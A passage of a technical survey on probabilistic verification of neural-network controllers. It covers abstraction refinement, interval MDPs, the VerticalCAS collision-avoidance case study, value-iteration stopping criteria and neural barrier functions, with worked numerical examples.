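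Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two standard control problems. In the first, the controller keeps a pendulum upright, and the state has two variables, angle and speed. In the second, cartpole, the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, and the state has four variables. The networks had three layers of 64 units, each action had a 0.2 probability of sticking, and the requirement covered seven steps.

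| | Pendulum | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| States in the model | about 160,000, then 225,000 after 50 refinements | up to about 75,000 |
| Time | about 50 minutes | about 30 minutes |

The experiment had no fixed threshold, so there is no single figure for the certified share of the starting region. For the pendulum, the bound was exactly zero on one side of the region, so no combination of sticky actions can topple it from there within seven steps. The 50 refinements enlarged the model by about 40% and uncovered further safe areas. For cartpole, Bacci (2021) reports in *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that most starting states had bounds near zero, with a few outliers reaching 0.33. A user who could accept a failure probability of 0.33 would therefore get a certificate for nearly the whole region, while one who needed 0.01 would have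 to refine further.

Seven steps is very short compared with the episodes of up to 1,000 steps in which Bacci and Parker trained these controllers. Verification over longer horizons timed out because, according to Bacci, the number of boxes grows exponentially. Each sticky action has two outcomes, so one starting box leads to at least 2⁷ = 128 boxes at the seventh step, unless some of them coincide or fail earlier. If the network's choice of action also cuts every box in two at each step, there are 4⁷, or about 16,000, and after 14 steps there would be about 268 million. Boxes still did better than listing every individual state to three decimal places, which took over five hours for anything beyond six steps.

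Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, call finite-time verification "of limited use" for systems that run indefinitely. Their method proves safety for unlimited time, but only for systems without randomness. It searches for a set of regions that the system never leaves. The proof is complete when every successor of a region lies inside a region that the program has already checked, because the system then cannot reach an unchecked state.

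Random behaviour makes such a set hard to find, since an unlucky series of actions can lead to almost any state. The answer over unlimited time may also not be useful. A system that fails with probability 1 in 1,000 at each step has a 63% chance of failing within 1,000 steps and is certain to fail eventually. Any sensible requirement for such a system includes a time limit, though the limit should be much longer than seven steps.

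### Policies that choose at random

In 2022, Bacci and Parker studied randomness in the policy rather than in the hardware. Some training methods produce networks that assign each action a probability, and the controller then picks an action at random according to those probabilities. This can help against an opponent who would exploit a predictable policy, or when the controller can't observe the whole state.

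Because the action probabilities differ from state to state, the model is an interval MDP, with a lower and an upper bound on the probability of every action in each cell. Bacci describes how to get these bounds. The network first computes a score z for each action and then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b).

The sum runs over all actions b. The program finds the highest and lowest score of an action in a cell by solving two mixed-integer linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't, and once these variables are fixed, the network is linear. The solver finds the exact range of each score, which interval arithmetic usually can't, but it may have to search through many combinations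 of active units.

The softmax isn't linear, so the program can't optimise the probabilities directly. Applying the softmax to an action's highest score and the other actions' lowest scores gives an upper bound on that action's probability. Suppose a car's score for braking ranges from 1 to 3 and its score for accelerating from 0 to 2. The probability of braking is then at most 0.95, from scores of 3 and 0, and at least 0.27, from scores of 1 and 2. But if the braking score is exactly 1 higher than the accelerating score throughout the cell, the true probability is 0.73. Even exact ranges for the scores lose the relation between them, just as interval arithmetic lost the relation between the two hidden units in the steering example.

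### Splitting by entropy

In a large cell, these bounds can be as wide as 0 to 1, which gives no information about what the policy does. The program measures each cell's probability spread, the largest gap between any action's upper and lower bounds, and splits the cell if the spread exceeds a limit φ. In the braking example the spread is 0.68, so a limit of 0.5 would trigger a split.

To decide where to cut, it does the following:

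1. Draw a fixed number of random points in the cell and run the network on them.
2. Take the action whose sampled probability varies most, and rescale its probabilities so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
3. For each direction in which a cut is allowed, sort the points along that direction.
4. Try every place to divide the sorted points into two groups, and calculate how well the division matches the probabilities.
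5. Make the cut with the best match.

The measure in step 4 is the binary cross-entropy. With m points, a label yᵢ of 1 for points on one side of the cut and 0 for those on the other, and rescaled probabilities pᵢ, it is

H = −(1/m) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

H is small when the points labelled 1 have high probabilities and the points labelled 0 have low ones. Suppose four points along one direction have braking probabilities of 0.90, 0.82, 0.58 and 0.50, which rescale to 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. A cut in the middle gives H = 0.11, and a cut after the first or third point gives 0.46, so the program cuts in the middle. The sampled probabilities then range from 0.82 to 0.90 in one half and from 0.50 to 0.58 in the other, which reduces the sampled spread from 0.40 to 0.08 in each half.

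Two corrections keep the rule from making useless cuts. If nearly all the samples have similar probabilities, the program gives more weight to the few that differ, which would otherwise hardly affect the result. It also sets a minimum width for each piece, because the best match is sometimes a very thin slice.

The samples also save time. The spread of the sampled probabilities can't exceed the true spread, so if it is already above φ, the program splits the cell without solving an optimisation problem. Otherwise, it runs the solver to check. As in Li and colleagues' program, an unlucky sample may cause a poor cut but not a false bound.

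If the spread is below φ at each of k steps, the range for the probability of a whole path is at most k times φ, so a longer horizon needs a smaller φ. Bacci's thesis justifies limiting the spread by stating that this range is below φᵏ and so shrinks with every step, but the range can grow. If each action on a path has a probability between 0.9 and 1, the path's probability after seven steps is between 0.48 and 1, a range of 0.52 rather than 0.1⁷. Bacci also reports that the number of cells increases exponentially as φ gets smaller, so choosing a smaller φ requires much more computation.

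Like Munos and Moore's local criteria, the rule can waste cells where the policy changes but safety doesn't depend on it, because the rule doesn't take the failure probability into account. On an empty road, a car may be equally safe braking or accelerating, yet the program will keep splitting a cell there until it has bounded the probability of each action to within φ.

### Cells with slanted sides

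The tests used three environments: a piston that has to keep a ball bouncing, a car that controls its distance to the vehicle ahead, and the pendulum again. Bacci limited each pendulum experiment to three hours. From some states in the ball environment, the piston can't reach the ball in time, so failure is certain whatever the policy does and no refinement can lower the bound.

The program's cells can be boxes, octagons (which add diagonal sides), or polygons whose sides have slopes chosen to match the network. In one section of the car's state space, the boundary between mostly accelerating and mostly braking is slanted. Dividing that section took 450 boxes, 334 octagons or 25 polygons with matching slopes.

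Slanted cells make probabilities hard to compute for a single network decision, but not here, because the certificate covers the worst starting state and the transition probabilities come from the policy. The probability of starting in a particular cell is therefore not needed. The slopes must be chosen in advance from samples of the network's behaviour, and they help most when the boundary is nearly straight.

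The program can also reuse cells to slow the growth in their number. When a successor lies entirely inside an earlier cell, the program continues with the earlier cell. The earlier cell's bound covers every point of the successor, so the result stays valid, but the larger cell may contain more dangerous points and give a looser bound.

### A robot pushed around by noise

A fault model or a random policy gives each box a few successors. Continuous noise from the environment, such as wind, may move a system anywhere, so following individual boxes no longer works. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) handles this case with a fixed set of cells. In the paper's example, a network with 32 hidden units steers a robot around obstacles in a plane using laser distance measurements, and Gaussian noise disturbs every move.

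They need an upper bound on the probability of moving from one cell to another. Their program combines the starting cell, the network, the robot's motion and the target cell into a single logical problem, and a solver checks whether any point of the starting cell has at least probability q of landing in the target. If the solver proves that no such point exists, q is a valid upper bound. The program narrows q down by repeated halving, which takes seven rounds for a precision of 0.01. With 100 cells there are 10,000 pairs, so this could take 70,000 solver runs, each including the whole network.

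The bounds are still loose. To keep the problem solvable, Sun and colleagues replace the probability of landing inside a cell with the probability of landing on the inner side of one of its edges, using the edge for which this is lowest. If the cell is a long strip as wide as one standard deviation of the noise, a robot aiming for the middle lands inside it with probability 0.38, but the bound is 0.69, the probability of landing on the inner side of a given long edge.

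With bounds like these, the probabilities of a cell's successors can add up to far more than 1. Suppose three successors have failure bounds of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, and the robot reaches them with probabilities of at most 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. Multiplying each failure bound by its maximum probability and adding the results gives 1.03, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. Sun and colleagues limit the successors' total probability to 1, as for an interval MDP with all the minimum probabilities set to zero. The bound is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68.

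They also merge successors that are far apart. One corner of a cell may often lead to A and the opposite corner to B. Suppose the probability of reaching each is at most 0.5, and the probability of failure from each is at most 0.4. Counted separately, A and B contribute 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 to the failure bound. But if at every point in the cell at least one of the two probabilities of being reached is below 0.05, the robot reaches A or B with probability at most 0.55, and together they contribute only 0.22. Counting them separately makes the same error as in the cart example, which added dangers that belong to different starting points. Splitting the cell corrected the error there, whereas merging reduces it without creating smaller starting cells.

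To tighten the remaining loose bounds, Sun and colleagues split cells with a heuristic that reuses the solver's output. When the solver finds a point with probability q, it returns that point, which is among the most likely in the cell to reach the target. The program draws a line through the point, at right angles to the robot's expected move, and shifts the line until the worst points all lie on one side. The piece with those points keeps the old bound, and the other piece gets a lower one. This uses more information than halving the cell's longest side, but each cut is based on a single target and may not help with others.

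In simulations, the method gave tighter bounds than the interval method of Lahijanian and colleagues at 3, 6 and 9 steps. Both methods used the same coarse cells, but Sun and colleagues say the older one needs very fine cells, so the comparison doesn't show which is better when fine cells are practical. They split only one large cell, near the centre of the workspace. For a neighbouring cell, they compared the bounds with about 10,000 simulated runs. All the bounds were above the simulated failure rate. Merging and splitting together came closest to it, but the gap still widened with every added step.

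### Training the network on the cells

All these programs spend much of their time working out what a network does inside a cell. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a network to take the same action everywhere in a cell. The network's inputs are the lower and upper ends of the cell's sides, so a verifier only has to run it once per cell. If a requirement fails in some cells, the program splits them along the variables that the requirement mentions and retrains the network on the finer cells, so refinement changes the controller as well as the analysis. On six control tasks, the networks trained this way passed all 16 checks of their requirements. For networks trained in the usual way, the verifier Verisig 2.0 confirmed 8 of 16. It didn't support the requirement in six of the others, which limits the comparison, but simulations found real violations in three of the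 16 cases. Trainify doesn't use probabilities. Its policies and environments are deterministic, and a requirement either holds or fails.

*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to policies that choose actions at random. The researchers divide the state space into a finite number of "decision units" and train the network on these. All the states in a unit then have the same action probabilities, which a program can find by running the network once. This removes the need for mixed-integer programs, probability spreads and entropy, and the model becomes an ordinary MDP instead of an interval one. The program also reuses cells based on the units, which slows the growth in the number of cells. The researchers report tighter bounds over longer horizons than the best earlier method, with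 less computation.

However, neither method can certify a network already trained on ordinary states. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) use counterexamples to refine models for unlimited time. They point out that Yang and colleagues' analysis, like both of Bacci and Parker's, covers only a finite number of steps in a deterministic environment. Such an environment can't represent a pilot who may or may not follow an instruction, which is the main source of uncertainty in aircraft collision avoidance.

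## 2021 to 2023: Splitting cells while the collision probability is computed

An analysis without probabilities cannot easily account for a pilot who sometimes ignores a warning. Katz and colleagues discuss two earlier studies of collision avoidance networks. Both studies allowed each aircraft a range of accelerations and checked whether any sequence of them leads to a collision. If the range is wide enough to be realistic, some sequence usually does, and the system then counts as unsafe however improbable that sequence is. For example, if a pilot has a one-in-five chance of accelerating the wrong way each second, independently of the other seconds, the probability of doing so for ten seconds in a row is about one in ten million.

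Katz and colleagues bound the probability instead, using one fixed set of cells for the whole encounter. Bacci and Parker's boxes multiply with every step, which limited their experiments to seven steps, whereas a fixed set of cells also works for forty. However, a cell's successors no longer line up with other cells, so the analysis has to assume the worst case for where they land.

### The encounter

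The networks come from VerticalCAS, an open-source system loosely modelled on part of ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision avoidance systems. ACAS X looks up its advice in a large table of numbers. Julian and others showed in 2019 that neural networks can approximate such a table with a thousandth of the storage. VerticalCAS advises one aircraft, the ownship, on whether to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. It is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which the two are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically at the same moment.

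| State variable | Range |
|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to the ownship | −8,000 to 8,000 ft |
| Ownship's vertical rate | −100 to 100 ft/s |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −100 to 100 ft/s |
| Time until the aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally | 0 to 40 s |
| Previous advisory | one of nine |

Each previous advisory has its own network. Each has four inputs, five hidden layers of 25 units and nine outputs, which score the nine possible advisories. These range from "clear of conflict" and "do not climb" to an instruction to climb at 2,500 feet per minute or more.

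The accelerations of both aircraft are random. Each second, the intruder accelerates at −g/8, 0 or g/8 with equal probability, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The ownship responds to the previous advisory, which represents a short delay. After an ordinary advisory to climb, it accelerates upwards at g/3 with probability 0.5, upwards at g/2 with probability 0.3, or downwards at g/3 with probability 0.2. After "clear of conflict", it holds its vertical rate or accelerates up or down at g/3, with almost equal probabilities. Each aircraft has three possible accelerations, so there are nine possible outcomes per second.

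Suppose the ownship is flying level and the intruder is 1,000 feet above it, descending at 90 feet per second. If the intruder holds its rate and the ownship accelerates upwards at g/3, the intruder is 1,000 − 90 − 5.4 = 904.6 feet above the ownship one second later.

Katz and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a reduced problem in which the intruder always descends at 90 feet per second. This leaves two continuous variables, the relative altitude and the ownship's vertical rate, plus the countdown and the previous advisory. They chose a steep descent because their early bounds were loosest at high vertical rates.

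### A bound for every cell

For each cell c, a network verifier lists the possible actions. Outcome i of an action has probability pᵢ and takes the cell to a region that touches one or more cells. Let U(c) be the bound on the failure probability for cell c, and U(c, a) the bound if the network takes action a there. If c touches the failure set, U(c) is 1. Otherwise,

- U(c, a) = Σᵢ pᵢ · max U(c′), where c′ runs over the cells that outcome i touches;
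- U(c) = max U(c, a), where a runs over the actions on the verifier's list.

Each maximum can make the bound too high. Katz and colleagues call the looseness from assuming the worst action "policy overapproximation error" and the looseness from assuming the worst landing cell "worst-case transition error".

The proof that U(c) is never too low follows the same steps as Bacci and Parker's. If the bounds hold for k − 1 steps, they also hold for k, because the network's action at any point of the cell is on the verifier's list, and each outcome takes that point into one of the cells the outcome touches.

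This argument requires pᵢ to be the same at every point of the cell. That holds in the aircraft model because the probabilities depend only on the previous advisory. If the probabilities varied within a cell, the model would have to be an interval MDP.

As with the cart on its track, the bound can be higher than the failure probability at every point of the cell, because there may be no single point from which every outcome leads to its worst landing cell.

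There is also a small loss at the edge of the failure set. The smallest cells in the full problem were 7.8 feet high. At that height, one cell runs from 93.75 to 101.56 feet, and because it touches the failure set, a separation of 101 feet counts as a near mid-air collision.

### Cutting along the network's decisions

Before computing any probabilities, the program divides the state space so that the network takes a single action in as many cells as possible. It starts with one cell that covers the whole space. If the verifier finds several possible actions in a cell and the cell is larger than a minimum size, the program splits it and checks the pieces. The network can only take actions in the pieces that were possible in the original cell, so the verifier checks only those.

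The simplest split halves every side, which cuts a four-dimensional cell into 16. Katz and colleagues also tried an "informed" split, which first runs the network at the corners of the cell. If two corners give different actions, the network must produce more than one action in the cell, so the program can split it without calling the verifier. It cuts only the dimensions along which neighbouring corners give different actions. For example, if a square cell has "climb" at both lower corners and "descend" at both upper ones, the program makes only one horizontal cut.

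When the network gives the same action at every corner of a cell, the program must still run the verifier, because a strip with a different action could run through the middle. Katz and colleagues used ReluVal, Wang and colleagues' verifier based on symbolic intervals, because it is fast on networks of this kind.

| How cells are split | Reduced problem | Full problem |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid of the smallest cells | 235.5 s | 16,000 s (estimate) |
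| Halving every side | 21.9 s | 2,500.3 s |
| Using the corners | 5.5 s | 655.6 s |

Using the corners was four times as fast as halving every side on both problems. Its advantage over the uniform grid fell from a factor of 43 on the reduced problem to about 24 on the full one. Networks with many inputs are also a problem, because a cell has 16 corners with four inputs but more than a million with 20. For these networks, Katz and colleagues suggest choosing which dimensions to split from the network's gradients, which show how strongly the output depends on each input.

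These cells represent the policy accurately, but the bound on the collision probability was still 1.0 in the reduced problem because cells stay large wherever the network's advice doesn't change. Suppose one cell covers all altitudes from 1,000 to 3,000 feet above the ownship, and the advice is "clear of conflict" throughout. A second later, an intruder descending at 90 feet per second is between 910 and 2,910 feet, so the landing region touches the cell below. The analysis then has to assume that an intruder at 3,000 feet also enters the lower cell within that second, a descent of 2,000 feet.

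### Two tests during value iteration

To reduce this error, the program also splits cells while it computes the probabilities. Each time it comes to a cell, it calculates the transition range, which is the largest difference between the bounds of the cells that a single outcome may reach:

transition range = maxᵢ [max U(c′) − min U(c′)].

As before, c′ runs over the cells that outcome i touches. If several actions are possible, the program uses the one with the largest range. The program splits the cell if this range is above a threshold and the cell is larger than the minimum size. A smaller cell has smaller landing regions, which touch fewer cells.

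Katz and colleagues illustrate this with the slippery square. In a cell near the pit, the network moves up, away from the danger. The four outcomes reach cells with these bounds:

| Outcome | Probability | Lowest bound | Highest bound | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, as intended | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slips down | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Slips left | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Slips right | 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

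The transition range is 0.10, so with a threshold of 0.05 the program splits the cell. Before the split, the cell's bound is 0.1 × (0.13 + 0.13 + 0.02) = 0.028. Suppose a downward slip from one piece then reaches only cells with a bound of 0.03, a downward slip from the other reaches only cells with a bound of 0.13, and nothing else changes. The first piece's bound is 0.1 × (0.03 + 0.13 + 0.02) = 0.018, and the other's is still 0.028. Both pieces have a transition range of 0.02, so the program splits neither again.

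The example also shows a weakness of the test, which ignores the probability of each outcome. The downward slip has a range of 0.10 but happens only one time in ten, so it can add at most 0.01 to the cell's bound. The intended move could add 0.07 if it had the same range, but the test would treat the two cases alike.

The other test applies to cells in which the network may take several actions. It uses the action range, which is the difference between the bounds for the worst and the best of these actions:

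action range = max U(c, a) − min U(c, a).

If the action range is above a separate threshold, the program splits the cell and runs the verifier on the pieces. Suppose the network moves up at some points in a cell, with a bound of 0.028, and right at others, with a bound of 0.060. The action range is the difference, 0.032, and a split may produce a piece in which the network only moves up. Far from the pit, both bounds might be zero, so the program would not split the cell even though the network chooses different actions within it. Bacci and Parker's rule for random policies, which does not depend on the danger, would split that cell.

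### What the tests take from Munos and Moore

Katz and colleagues credit Munos and Moore with the idea of refining cells while computing the solution, on the assumption that most of a state space needs little detail. The two tests also resemble Munos and Moore's local criteria. The transition range is similar to the difference between the values at a cell's corners, but it compares the cells the system may enter next. The action range corresponds to splitting where the policy switches, but it also accounts for how much the switch matters for safety.

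Katz and colleagues left out the interpolation between corners. They also left out influence and variance, so both of their tests are local and ignore how much a cell affects the others.

This matters because the final certificate covers only encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft meet. The program splits two cells that both have a transition range of 0.1, even if aircraft starting at 40 seconds enter one in a fifth of encounters and the other in one encounter in 10,000. Removing the looseness in the often-visited cell could lower the bound at the start by up to 0.02, while removing it in the other could lower the bound by only 0.00001.

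A good controller makes this worse because it keeps the aircraft away from most states where a collision is imminent, and these are the states where the bounds vary most from cell to cell. In the reduced problem, the program put its smallest cells in a dense band around them. Some of that effort is useful, since every path to a collision passes through the band. But some of these states may be almost impossible to reach from 40 seconds away, and the tests can't identify them.

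Errors below the threshold can also add up. If every cell has a transition range of at most t, the worst-case choice of landing cell adds at most t to the bound per step, or 40t over 40 steps. For t = 0.1, the total is 4, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. For t = 0.005, the lowest threshold Katz and colleagues used, it is 0.2. Cells at the minimum size may exceed the threshold and add more. A low threshold therefore doesn't ensure a tight bound, although the bounds in the experiments were much tighter than these worst-case totals.

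### Stopping value iteration early

The program starts every cell outside the failure set at zero, so the proof that U(c) is an upper bound applies only to the finished values. If the program stops early, it may report a number below the true failure probability.

The error can be large. Suppose a system fails with probability 0.001 at each step and otherwise stays where it is. The computed failure probability is 0.001 after one update and 0.001999 after two. If the program stops when a value changes by less than 0.001, it stops there and reports a failure probability of about 0.2%, although the system is certain to fail eventually.

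In *Optimistic Value Iteration*, Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) point out that the usual tolerance of one in a million has no formal relation to the size of the final error. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) covers the more general case of two-player games. For these games, the only known guarantee for iteration from below requires a number of rounds doubly exponential in the number of states, so the guarantee has no practical use.

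Hartmanns and Kaminski found a solution that is often faster than running a second sequence of values from above. Their program runs ordinary value iteration until it seems to have converged, adds a small margin to every value and updates these raised values once. If none of them increases, they are valid upper bounds. This works because value iteration starts at zero, below the raised values, and an update never reverses the order of two sets of values. So if updating the raised values doesn't increase them, value iteration from zero can never exceed them.

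In their example, the true probability is 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.05, ordinary value iteration stops at 0.42, because the last change was only 0.02. Adding 0.05 gives a guess of 0.47, but the next update raises it to 0.476, so the program rejects the guess and continues. A few rounds later, the value is 0.474 and the guess is 0.524. The update lowers the guess to 0.519 and raises no other state's guess, which proves that the true probability is at most 0.519. In most of their tests, the program took less than 50% longer than ordinary value iteration. In theory it might never find a guess that passes, but it always did in the tests.

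The aircraft problem avoids the difficulty because of its countdown. A near mid-air collision can only happen when the countdown reaches zero, and each step lowers the countdown by one second. The value of a cell at 12 seconds therefore depends only on cells at 11 seconds. If each cell covers a single second of the countdown and the cells stay fixed, all values up to k seconds are final after k rounds, and the computation finishes after 40 rounds.

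Interrupting a program after 30 rounds would still give badly wrong results, because every cell at 40 seconds would be zero. But stopping when the changes become small is safe here, up to the tolerance. In round k, only the cells at k seconds change, from zero to their final values. If all these changes are below the tolerance, so are all the bounds at k seconds. The bounds at longer countdowns are weighted averages of those bounds or lower ones, so they can't exceed the tolerance either.

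The slippery square and most control problems have no countdown, so the method needs a check like the one from Hartmanns and Kaminski before its result counts as a certificate.

### Results for the descending intruder

On the reduced problem, Katz and colleagues measured the highest bound among all cells at 40 seconds. The last column below divides the fall in the bound by the extra running time compared with the row above.

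| Thresholds | Cells | Time | Bound | Fall per added second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting during value iteration | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 | |
| Transition range 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 | 0 |
| Transition range 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 | 0.0018 |
| Transition range 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 | 0.00035 |
| Transition range 0.005, action range 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 | 0.0000008 |

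At first, doubling the number of cells did not lower the bound, as with the first 71 cells on the windy track. The two lower thresholds then brought it down from a useless value to about 3% in 22 more minutes. The step from 0.1 to 0.005 made the largest relative reduction, dividing the bound by 12, while the step before it divided the bound by less than 3. By the measure in the last column, the step to 0.005 was only a fifth as productive as the one before it, but that measure is absolute and so favours early steps, when there is more to remove.

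Adding the action test was inefficient by either measure. It quadrupled the running time but lowered the bound by only about an eighth, and the gain per added second was about 450 times smaller than in the previous step. The running time rose much more than the number of cells, plausibly because the program has to call the verifier again after each of these splits. Katz and colleagues suggest that the test made little difference because the cells already followed the network's decisions closely. They did not report a run that used the extra 80 minutes to lower the transition threshold further, which might have reduced the bound more.

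A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have 236 million cells. The final set has 12 million, about 5% as many, or under 4% without the action test. If each cell took as long as in the run with 8.9 million cells, the uniform grid would take about 11 hours instead of 26 minutes. Its bound would be at least as low, since all its cells would be as small as the smallest the program makes. Nobody ran it, so it is unknown how much using fewer cells raises the bound.

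### Ten days for the full problem

The full problem lets the intruder's vertical rate vary too. The computation took about ten days on nine processor cores, and Katz and colleagues had to raise the threshold for the action range gradually as it ran. The result is a bound of 0.0605 on the probability of a near mid-air collision from any state 40 seconds before the aircraft meet.

The worst cell has the intruder about 660 feet below the ownship and descending at about 78 feet per second, while the ownship descends at almost 100. If neither aircraft accelerated, the ownship would pass through the intruder's altitude after about 30 seconds and be roughly 200 feet below it when they met, so a modest change in either rate could cause a near miss. For more ordinary encounters with "clear of conflict" as the previous advisory, the bounds are lower:

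| Vertical rates at the start | Bound at 40 seconds |
|---|---|
| Both aircraft level | 0.0473 |
| Ownship climbing at 60 ft/s, intruder level | 0.0462 |
| Both climbing at 60 ft/s | 0.0437 |
| Worst case over all rates, altitudes and advisories | 0.0605 |

These figures apply once an encounter has begun, so they are not collision rates per flight. They are calculated assuming that the pilot accelerates the wrong way a fifth of the time after an advisory to climb or descend.

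With one more continuous variable, the full computation used about 250 times as much processor time as the longest run on the reduced problem, though on slower processors and with different thresholds. The cells in the worst region are 0.78 feet per second wide, and covering the intruder's range of rates with cells of that width would make a uniform grid 256 times larger. This rough comparison gives no evidence that uneven cells did much to slow the growth from the extra variable. If a fourth continuous variable increased the time by the same factor, the computation would take about seven years instead of ten days.

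### Comparison with simulation and the lookup table

To judge how tight the bounds are, Katz and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations from each of a set of starting points. They also computed the collision probability for the lookup table that the networks imitate. The proved bounds, the simulation results and the table's probabilities are high in the same places. For level flight, the proved bound is close to the other two figures at every value of the countdown and never below them.

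The simulations are a useful check on the proof and the program, because a simulated rate clearly above the bound would reveal an error in one of them. They are less useful for judging how tight the bound is. If the true probability is 4%, 1,000 runs typically give an estimate within 1.2 percentage points of it, which is too imprecise to show whether a bound of 4.73% is nearly exact or a fifth too high.

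Katz and colleagues interpolated between the lookup table's entries, so the figures for the table are not bounds. The bounds for the networks are slightly higher than these figures. Some of the difference must come from the worst-case assumptions, and some may be real, because the networks don't copy the table perfectly, but the comparison doesn't show how much comes from each.

Early in the project, the analysis also exposed an error in how the researchers had generated the networks' policy. They say this error might otherwise have been easy to overlook.

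### How far the method generalises

Vinzent and colleagues describe the work as "specialized to a case study in flight control", but Katz and colleagues present it as a general method. They write that it can bound the probability of any requirement expressed in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the aircraft eventually collide". They also propose applying it to self-driving cars.

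The formula for U(c) and the two tests are not specific to aircraft, and Katz and colleagues explain them with the slippery square. But the aircraft study is the only large experiment, and it has advantages that other problems may lack. Its countdown limits the computation to 40 rounds and prevents returns to earlier states. In a system that allows such returns, worst-case errors can reinforce themselves, as with the robot that never got away from the edge.

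Vinzent and colleagues also object that the method doesn't handle transitions whose probabilities are unknown. This seems easy to fix, because the formula already uses the worst action and could use the worst of several possible transitions in the same way. The bound would still be valid, but looser.

Other limits are harder to remove:

- **Few inputs.** Because of the curse of dimensionality, Katz and colleagues say that the method suits controllers whose inputs are physical quantities such as speed and altitude, and that it won't scale to images.
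- **Small networks.** Each network here has only 125 hidden units. Larger ones take the verifier longer, especially on large cells, so using fewer cells doesn't always save time.
- **Finitely many outcomes.** Wind with a normal distribution doesn't fit the model directly. One could divide the distribution into intervals and treat each interval as one outcome, but the landing regions would then be larger and touch more cells.

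More computation can't reduce the limit set by the assumed behaviour of the pilots and aircraft. The model draws the ownship's acceleration afresh every second, so ten wrong responses in a row are very improbable. A real pilot who misunderstands an advisory may well keep going the wrong way for ten seconds, and the certificate gives this almost no weight. Adding a variable for whether the pilot is confused would represent such mistakes better, but it would at least double the number of states and require an estimate of how often pilots get confused. Katz and colleagues consider their model conservative and plan to study how other models of the aircraft's response would change the results.

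## 2022 to 2026: Barrier functions and tighter transition models

The finite models described so far assign one number to each cell, so they can't represent progress within a cell. This is why metre-wide cells gave the robot on the line a bound of 1. A barrier function assigns a number to every point, so it doesn't have this limitation.

### How a barrier function bounds the risk

Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, use four conditions. For some numbers γ and β, neither of them negative, the function B has to satisfy:

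- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state;
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every failure state;
- B(x) ≤ γ at every starting state;
- from every safe state x, the expected value of B after one step is at most B(x) + β.

The probability of failing within H steps is then at most γ + βH. This follows from averaging B over a very large number of runs, each lasting H steps or until it fails. B is at most γ at the start, and its average grows by at most β per step, so the final average is at most γ + βH. B is at least 1 at the end of every failed run and at least 0 at the end of every other run, so the share of failed runs can't exceed the final average.

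For the robot, let B(x) = 9^(−2x), where x is the distance from the edge in metres. B is 1 at the edge and larger beyond it. A half-metre step forward divides B by 9 and a step back multiplies it by 9. Its expected value after one step is therefore 0.9 · B/9 + 0.1 · 9B = B, so β is 0 and the bound holds for any number of steps. If the robot starts at least one metre from the edge, the bound is 1/81. This is nine times the bound that half-metre cells gave, but still far below 1.

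In most noisy systems β is positive. Suppose a vehicle's steering halves its distance d from the centre line at each step, and wind then adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The vehicle starts within 1 metre of the line and fails if it strays more than 10 metres from it. With B = d²/100, γ is 0.01. The expected value of d² after a step is d²/4 + 0.25, so the expected value of B grows by at most 0.0025 per step, which is β. The bound on the probability of failure within ten steps is 0.01 + 10 · 0.0025 = 0.035, and the bound reaches 1 after 396 steps.

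Choosing B = d⁴/10,000 instead gives γ = 0.0001 and β = 0.0000225, so the bound for ten steps is 0.000325. This is about 100 times lower for the same system because the new function stays flatter near the line and rises more steeply towards the failure set.

The standard way to find a barrier function is to search among polynomials that are sums of squares, which can't be negative. Higher-degree polynomials allow a better shape but take more memory. Mathiesen and colleagues instead train a neural network to be the barrier function, so the network is part of the certificate whether or not the controller is also a network.

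### Proving the conditions cell by cell

The four conditions must hold at every state, and nobody can check that by algebra for a trained network. Mathiesen and colleagues therefore divide the state space into boxes and use CROWN to bound the network above and below by linear functions in each one. To bound the expected value of B after a step, they also divide the noise into pieces. For each box and piece of noise, a linear function of the state and the noise bounds the next value of B. At a given state, the piece's contribution to the expected value depends only on its probability and the mean of the noise in it, so a program can add up the pieces exactly.

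The robot's function shows why cells must be small in some places. In a cell covering the first centimetre from the edge, B varies by 4.3%. Interval bounds ignore that B before the step and its expected value after the step depend on the same position, so they only prove that β is at most 0.043. Over 100 steps, this adds 4.3 to the probability bound. The best linear bounds limit β to 0.00024, which adds 0.024. Halving the cell's width divides the error by about four with linear bounds, but only by two with intervals. One metre from the edge, B is 81 times smaller, so linear bounds give the same error with cells nine times as wide.

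Mathiesen and colleagues' program finds such places by branch and bound, checking each condition separately. To show that B is at least 1 on the failure set, it looks for the lowest value of B there. Suppose B lies between 0.8 and 1.1 in one box and between 1.2 and 1.5 in another. The lowest value is at most 1.1, so it can't be in the second box, and the program discards that box. It then halves the remaining boxes and bounds B on each half. It stops when every lower bound has reached 1 or when the upper and lower bounds on the lowest value are close enough.

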